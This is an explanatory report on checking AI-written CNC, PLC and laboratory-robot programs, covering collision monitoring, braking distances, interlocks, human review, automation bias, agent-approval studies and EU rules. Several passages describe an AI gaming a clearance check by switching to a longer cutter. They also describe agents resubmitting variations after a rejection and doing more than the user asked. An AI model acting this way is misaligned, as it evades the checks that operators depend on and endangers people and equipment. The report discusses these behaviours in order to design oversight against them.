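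Nie and colleagues tried 35 tasks in simulation and 15 with a real robot in a single room. In simulation, VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of tasks with each of five language models, while the three systems they compared it with stayed below 60%. With the real robot, the numbers of successful tasks out of 15 were:

| Language model | Python code without checks | VeBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-8B | 3 | 12 |
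| GPT-4o | 6 | 14 |

VeBot could repair a program up to five times, whereas the unchecked code had one attempt. Two other systems that also allowed five repairs succeeded on 5 to 8 tasks with these two models. VeBot's lead over them could come from its simpler language, its clearer error messages or its checks against the map, and the experiment does not separate these. Nie and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rate, so we don't know how many dangerous moves VeBot would miss or how many safe ones it would block. A task counted as successful if the program ran without errors or failures, so a program could pass without doing what the user wanted.

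Checking a program in segments may reveal a problem after the robot has already carried out earlier steps, which matters more in manufacturing than at home. In VeBot's example, the robot has already picked up a remote control when the check finds that it cannot reach the delivery point. The language model can then plan another route. But if a check at step seven found that a laboratory robot could not reach the incubator, the robot might already have used up the sample in step three. For work that cannot be undone, it is safer to check the whole program first and use the segment checks to confirm that the surroundings have not changed. An obstacle that moves after a segment has passed its check still requires another safeguard, and Nie and colleagues leave moving surroundings to future work.

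### Collision avoidance on the controller

Milling machines can have a similar safeguard in the controller itself. Siemens' *CNC-simulator*, a catalogue entry for ModuleWorks software, describes a digital model of the machine that tests the controller's calculated moves while the machine is running. If the model predicts a collision, the controller can stop the machine before it happens. Because the model uses the controller's moves, it avoids the risk that a separate simulator might interpret the G-code differently. It also covers movements that an operator makes by hand.

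The model still has to match the real setup. Some controls can measure where a clamping device is. HEIDENHAIN's *TNC7 User's Manual Setup and Program Run* (2024) explains how an operator chooses a 3D model of a vise and then touches the real vise at several points with a probe. The control moves the model into position and shows the estimated distance between the model and the real vise. This would catch a vise that is 20 mm to one side of its planned position.

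Probing the fixture may not reveal that the 3D model is wrong, because according to HEIDENHAIN, the control cannot identify differences between the model and the real fixture. If someone has bolted taller jaws to the vise, all the probed points may still fit the model even though the tops of the jaws are missing from it. The probe can also hit the vise during the measurement, because the control does not yet have the vise's position. If the operator cancels the procedure, the control shows a warning and stops monitoring the fixture.

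Collision monitoring can also be off when an operator needs it most. Machinery's *Dynamic collision monitoring (DCM) on iTNC 530 (MC 422B only)*, which describes an older HEIDENHAIN control, says the operator has to switch monitoring off after an error message, when the machine parts are already close together. It also warns that the function can reduce the danger of collision but not eliminate it.

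### How much room does a stop need?

Even a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. Beckhoff's *Axis collision monitoring* (2023), a manual for controls that keep two slides on a machine apart, calculates the braking distance as:

```
braking distance = v² / (2·a)
```

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. The machine also travels some distance before the brakes take effect. Suppose an axis moves at 30 metres a minute, or 0.5 m/s, decelerates at 5 m/s² and needs 10 milliseconds to react:

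```
reaction:  0.5 × 0.01      = 0.005 m =  5 mm
braking:   0.5² / (2 × 5)  = 0.025 m = 25 mm
total:                                 30 mm
```

With the same deceleration and delay, other speeds give:

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/min | 1.7 mm | 2.8 mm | 4.4 mm |
| 30 m/min | 5 mm | 25 mm | 30 mm |
| 60 m/min | 10 mm | 100 mm | 110 mm |

A monitor that reacted only when the tool was 5 mm from a clamp would prevent a collision at 10 m/min, but at 30 m/min the tool would hit the clamp before it began to slow down. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, and if two slides move toward each other, their stopping distances add up.

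Controllers avoid this problem by checking positions before the machine reaches them. Murtezaoglu, a ModuleWorks executive, reports in *A crash-free future?* that one control supplied about one second of future positions, which is 500 mm of travel at 30 m/min. The axis in the example stops in about 0.11 seconds, including its reaction time, so almost 0.9 seconds remain for the calculation. A different control stops the program before any block that would bring two monitored objects within 5 mm of each other (HEIDENHAIN, 2015). This small gap is enough because the machine has not yet started the dangerous move.

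A stop that prevents a collision can still ruin the part. Beckhoff warns that the axes normally leave the programmed path when they stop for a predicted collision, so a cutter in the metal at that moment may gouge it. Beckhoff's collision monitor also works only after the machine has found its reference positions, so it is inactive just after power-up.

### Why interlocks must not depend on the program

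Collision avoidance protects the machine and the part. It is not reliable enough to protect a person's hand, because it depends on a model that someone in the workshop sets up, and an operator can switch it off. Interlocks and emergency stops should do that, regardless of what the machine program does.

The motor program with its two instructions in the wrong order cannot start the motor while the guard is open if the guard's switch also controls a separate safety relay that cuts the motor's power. This is true even if the AI leaves the guard out of the program altogether. But if the interlock is only a line in the same PLC program, an edit that breaks the program can break the interlock too. Likewise, an emergency stop button that is only an input to the program does nothing if the program ignores it.

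The protective function can run on a computer, provided that the AI cannot change its code or settings, bypass it or reset it. When someone closes the guard, the machine program may still be commanding the motor to run, as it would if the start button were jammed, so the safety circuit should keep the power off until a person presses a separate reset button. Engineers also have to decide in advance how each machine can stop safely. Cutting all power would stop a mill's spindle, but it could also let a vertical axis drop or stop a reactor's cooling pump.

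The basic standard for such functions is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its general part (IEC, 2010) covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, and is meant to help committees write standards for particular industries. Machine builders also use ISO 13849 for the safety-related parts of control systems and ISO 10218, revised in 2025, for industrial robots.

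IEC 61508 distinguishes equipment and its ordinary control system from the safety-related systems that protect people when something goes wrong. CENELEC's *CLC IEC/TR 61508-0:2019* (2019), an introduction to the series, explains how hazards, safety functions and safety integrity are related. If a motor drives a blade behind a guard, the hazard is that a hand could reach the moving blade. The safety function is to remove power when the guard opens, and safety integrity is how reliably it does so. A generated program that carried out this function would become part of the safety-related system and would need the same evidence of reliability as the rest of that system.

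Testing alone could hardly supply that evidence. If the limit were one dangerous failure in a million hours, a team would have to run the function for about three million hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. That is more than 340 years on one machine. The team would have to start again after any edit by the AI, whereas a separate safety relay stays the same from one generated program to the next.

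Interlocks act only on the hazards their designers chose and the signals they receive. A door interlock keeps people away from a moving cutter, but it does not stop the cutter from hitting a clamp behind the closed door, and it cannot detect whether a robot is dispensing the wrong reagent.

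## What should a person review before the machine moves?

Interlocks and automatic checks miss some faults, such as a misplaced clamp in the cutter's path. Machinists look for these by reading the program and watching its simulation at a desk, then supervising the first run at the machine, called the prove-out. If an AI writes hundreds of programs, nobody has time to do both thoroughly for every one, so a workshop has to decide which programs a person reviews, what that person sees, and who may overrule a checker.

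### The prove-out, step by step

Modern Machine Shop's *Key CNC Concept #10* describes how to verify a new program on the machine. Even a perfect program goes wrong if someone has measured a tool or the origin incorrectly, so the setup comes first. For the slot program, the operator confirms that tool 1 is the 10 mm cutter, that its entry in the tool table is right, and that the clamps match the setup sheet. Several runs follow:

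| Run | What the operator does | Faults that a desk review can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine lock | Runs the program quickly while the axes stay still | A command that this controller refuses |
| Dry run | Moves the axes slowly, with the clamps fitted but no workpiece | A path through a clamp, travel beyond an axis limit |
| Air cut | Repeats the run at the programmed speeds | A rapid move in place of a cutting move |
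| First approach | Fits the workpiece and runs one line at a time, slowly | A wrong tool length or origin |
| First cut | Makes the tool leave extra metal, then measures | Small errors in size from the tool or the machine |
| Finished part | Measures every feature against the drawing | Distortion, poor finish, a missing feature |

The operator keeps a finger on the button that pauses the motion, called feed hold, throughout. The air cut is necessary because the operator controls all speeds during a dry run, so rapid and cutting moves look the same. The air cut runs at the programmed speeds, so a drill that plunges at rapid speed is easy to spot.

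The first approach needs care because most programs bring the tool to within 0.1 inch (2.5 mm) of the workpiece at rapid speed, a gap too small to judge in the earlier runs. The controller's screen helps by showing how far the tool still has to travel in the current move. Suppose a move should end 5 mm above the plate, but a wrong entry in the tool table sends the tip 30 mm too low. If the operator pauses with the tip 10 mm above the plate, the screen will show 35 mm to go instead of 5 mm.

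For the first cut, the operator can enter the length of a 120 mm cutter as 120.2 mm, so that the slot comes out 1.8 mm deep instead of 2 mm. If the slot measures 1.83 mm, the operator changes the entry to 120.03 mm and runs the tool again, which brings the slot to full depth without cutting too deep. The extra 0.03 mm might come from a slightly wrong tool measurement, which nobody could find by reading the program.

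According to Modern Machine Shop, the machine-lock run is unnecessary for programs from CAM software because their syntax is normally correct. That makes sense if someone has tested the post-processor, but G-code written directly by a language model should still go through this run. The article also recommends verifying a program again after major changes and warns that operators start to skip steps as they gain confidence.

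A prove-out is practical when it covers a long production run of identical parts, but much less so when an AI writes a new program for every part. At half an hour each, 936 prove-outs would take 468 hours, or almost 12 working weeks.

A slow first run reveals less on other machines. Switching a PLC's inputs on and off by hand may never produce the combination that triggers a fault. Laboratory staff can run a protocol with coloured water, which would reveal a collision or a missed well but not a wrong bottle of reagent.

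### Four ways to combine a checker and a reviewer

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 programs, 50 of them unsafe. A checker misses 10% of the unsafe programs and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest:

```
unsafe but accepted:   50 × 0.10  =   5
safe and accepted:    950 × 0.98  = 931
accepted in total:                  936
rejected in total:    45 + 19     =  64
```

A reviewer who reads the accepted programs sees 936, and 5 of them (about one in 187) are unsafe. The table compares this arrangement with three others, assuming that the reviewer misses 30% of the unsafe programs when they make up 2% or less of the total, and 20% when they make up 5%. In the last row, 736 of the accepted programs run without review because they fall within limits that engineers approved in advance, and one of those 736 is unsafe.

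| Arrangement | Programs reviewed | Unsafe among them | Unsafe programs that run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checker, then reviewer | 936 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Reviewer, then checker | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Reviewer sees only rejections | 64 | 45 | 5, plus any released by mistake |
| Automatic release within limits | 200 | 4 | 2.2 |

These results depend on the assumed rates, and the first two rows also assume the reviewer and the checker miss different programs. If the same faults are hard for both to catch, more will get through, as with any common-cause failure.

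Running the checker before the human review suits new programs whose errors would be costly or permanent. The checker removes the crude errors, so the reviewer can concentrate on problems it cannot detect, such as clamps that won't hold the part. At five minutes each, reading 936 programs takes 78 hours and catches 3.5 unsafe ones, or one for about every 22 hours of reading. That much reading is reasonable if a bad program could destroy a turbine housing, but not if it would only spoil a cheap bracket.

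Human review before the automatic checks makes sense when people correct the programs, as the Cluj-Napoca staff did when they restored G43, because the software then checks the version that will run. But the reviewer spends time on typing errors that software finds in a fraction of a second. Automatic checks take little time, so a workshop can run them both before the review and after any edit.

Reviewing only the rejections saves the most time. Most of the rejected programs are also unsafe, so the reviewer has a good reason to look closely. But the 5 unsafe programs that the checker accepted run without review. This may be acceptable for plastic parts on an enclosed 3D printer, where a failure wastes some material and a few hours.

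Automatic release suits repeated work with small variations. After proving out the slot program, engineers might let the AI choose any slot length from 20 to 80 mm, with the same tool, depth and clamps. They would have to test the limits carefully, including the longest slot, because nobody would check the individual programs. With Ginkgo's form for GPT-5, people similarly approved the ingredients and permitted volumes in advance.

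A workshop can use several of these arrangements together. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then releases those on an approved list, and sends everything else to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. How much a machine program differs from earlier ones also matters, because a successful prove-out is evidence about the next similar job.

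The categories of commands that need approval must not be too broad. Ren and colleagues suggest that an AI could wait for approval before sending commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or consume samples. Those commands cover most of what a laboratory robot does, so asking about each one would produce too many requests. A reviewer could avoid this by approving a whole protocol at once.

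### Why people miss rare faults

A reviewer who reads 20 of the 936 accepted programs a day comes across an unsafe one about every nine working days. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One reason is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner on each image.

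Those volunteers spent only seconds on each image. A machinist with several minutes and a simulation might do better, but 5 in 936 is a lower rate than any in that experiment.

The checker's approval can also make the reviewer less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other available information contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. All the students could see gauges that were always correct. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3%. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time.

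Both effects are likely when the checker comes first, because the unsafe programs that reach the reviewer are rare and have already passed the checker. A better AI would make them rarer. If 5 of the 1,000 programs were unsafe, about one in every 2,000 programs the same checker accepted would be unsafe. At 20 programs a day, the reviewer would see an unsafe one roughly every five months. Fewer unsafe programs would run, but the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of those the checker missed.

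*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an AI's output to test whether people catch them. Adding 20 unsafe programs to the 936 would raise the unsafe share from 0.5% to 2.6%, which might also keep the reviewer more alert. Measuring the reviewer's performance would take a while, because someone who caught 14 of the 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The approval system must block planted programs even if the reviewer accepts them. The paper also suggests moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI.

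### How people approve the actions of AI agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people supervise AI agents that handle everyday tasks. 113 people without a software background followed an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money, sending information and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

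One group of people approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions, the model about 54%, and the third group about 40%.

The rules did worst mainly because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved many of the unwanted actions when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, a person approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. Almost two in five actions were unwanted, so rarity can't explain these approvals. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so the experiment doesn't show which feature made the difference.

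The number of requests may also matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a thought experiment in which one system sends a reviewer five requests a day and another sends five hundred. After 300 harmless requests, the reviewer in the second case is likely to approve a dangerous one out of habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found signs of the same problem in 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. A message that reads only "Run SLOT.NC?" also leaves out the effects, which depend on what is in the file.

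People who approve fewer actions themselves may still be supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting can work well for software, but a person at a machine can realistically do it only during a slow prove-out.

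For generated code, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends reviewing the code and approving the agent's actions as separate checks. Only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did. The same separation applies to manufacturing machines. An engineer at a desk can check days earlier whether the program is right, but someone who can see the clamps needs to decide, just before the run, whether it may run on this machine.

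None of these studies involved machinists. *MillBill*, CycleBench and PLCWorld measure how good the programs are, not how well people spot the faulty ones, and Ren and colleagues don't report how accurately people approve laboratory protocols. Machinists might do better than Yan's volunteers because they know their machines and would have to deal with a crash, or worse because a G-code file is harder to judge than a request to delete a message. Researchers could test this by giving machinists AI-written programs with known faults at realistic rates, with and without a checker's verdict.

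### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer can't read several thousand lines of coordinates with equal care, so the approval screen should direct attention to the places where a fault is most likely. For a deeper version of the slot, it might show:

```
last proven program:  slot plate, drawing revision A
changes:              line 2, T1 became T4 (a longer cutter)
                      line 5, H1 became H4
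                      line 6, Z-2 became Z-3
simulated part:       whole surface within 0.1 mm of revision B
not checked:          clamp positions, bending of the cutter
attempts:             4 drafts; 3 rejected because the holder
                      came too close to a clamp
if it goes wrong:     the plate is scrap and the tool may break
```

The list of changes shows that the AI did more than deepen the slot. The failed attempts suggest that it chose a longer cutter to get past the clearance check. The simulated part is perfect, but the screen lists bending as unchecked, and a longer cutter bends much more. The reviewer can ask for a shallower pass or a different clamp. With only the final program and a message that all checks had passed, the reviewer would have had little reason to look at the tool.

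The number of attempts is also useful, because each extra draft is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong one. If there is no proven program to compare against, the screen should show this, because the whole program is then new.

A picture of the simulated part next to the design, with the differences highlighted in colour, can expose a missing feature faster than text. It also shows the program's effect, which the approval requests in the 31 file reports failed to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that such requests also show whether the user can recover from an action. The paper notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user asked. For example, an AI-written program may drill four holes that are not on the drawing even though every line is within the machine's limits.

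Conventional software should assemble this information, not the AI that wrote the program. The AI's summary might leave out a change that it misunderstood. The Singapore Consensus warns of attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias in reviewers. If the AI provides an explanation, the reviewer should look at the drawing and the list of changes before reading it.

### Who may override a rejection?

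In the example, 19 of the 64 rejected programs are safe, so overriding the checker will sometimes be right. But if it is right every week, overriding can become a habit, even though the other 45 rejected programs are unsafe.

The AI must not be able to override a rejection or work around it. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. When a person rejects a machine job, the job should therefore stay closed until a person reopens it. Otherwise the AI can keep submitting variations until a tired reviewer approves one.

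The person who overrides a rejection should understand the machine and the reason for the rejection, and should not benefit from a quick release. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this role separation. An operator who is behind schedule has an incentive to dismiss a warning about a clamp. A workshop with only one employee can't separate the roles, but a full prove-out of every overridden program would at least provide a second check.

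Correcting the checker's input is usually better than ignoring its result. Suppose the checker rejects a program because its 5 mm safety zone around a clamp is too wide. An engineer who has measured the clamp can reduce the zone to 2 mm, record the reason and run the check again. The checker then still tests the rest of the program, whereas a "run anyway" button would skip the whole check. Any override should apply to one exact file and one setup, so that it doesn't also release later versions. Nobody should have a button that overrides an interlock during normal production.

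### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation both matter here, and a 2026 amendment changed how they interact. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, did not change Article 14, but the article will no longer apply directly to machinery. Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, including the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The European Union cites possible overlaps between the two laws as a reason for the change. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body,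 a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

| Date | What applies to machinery |
| --- | --- |
| Until 19 January 2027 | The older Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| By 2 August 2028 | Added requirements for high-risk AI, reflecting those of the AI Act |

Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that the amendment left the January 2027 date in place. For about 18 months after that date, the general machine safety rules will apply without the added AI requirements. The AI Act's high-risk rules for other products also start later, on 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

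These requirements may not cover an AI that writes machine programs. An AI system generally counts as high-risk in this context only if it is a machine or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body. The amended AI Act excludes systems used solely for purposes such as automation, performance optimisation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that writes milling programs is probably not high-risk if interlocks protect the operator from any bad program.

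An AI that writes the PLC code for the guard is harder to classify. A fault in that code could injure someone, but the AI might never be part of the machine. The European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists six categories that always need outside assessment, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. That category fits an AI that wrote the code beforehand less well than one that performs the protective function itself.

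The European Union's Machinery Regulation also sets safety requirements that apply no matter who or what wrote the program. A movable guard with an interlock must prevent dangerous functions from starting while it is open, and must trigger a stop if it opens. If a person could reach the hazard before the danger has passed, as with a heavy blade that keeps spinning after its motor loses power, the guard must stay locked until it is safe. Guards must not be easy to bypass, and if part of an interlocking guard fails, the failure must stop the machine or keep it from starting.

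The regulation also requires the information needed to control a machine to be unambiguous, easy to understand and not so extensive that it overloads the operator. A built-in approval screen that showed only thousands of lines of G-code would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. These rules apply to the machine's manufacturer and do not require a workshop to have a person approve each program. The workshop can therefore choose among the four arrangements, as long as it meets its general duty to protect its staff.
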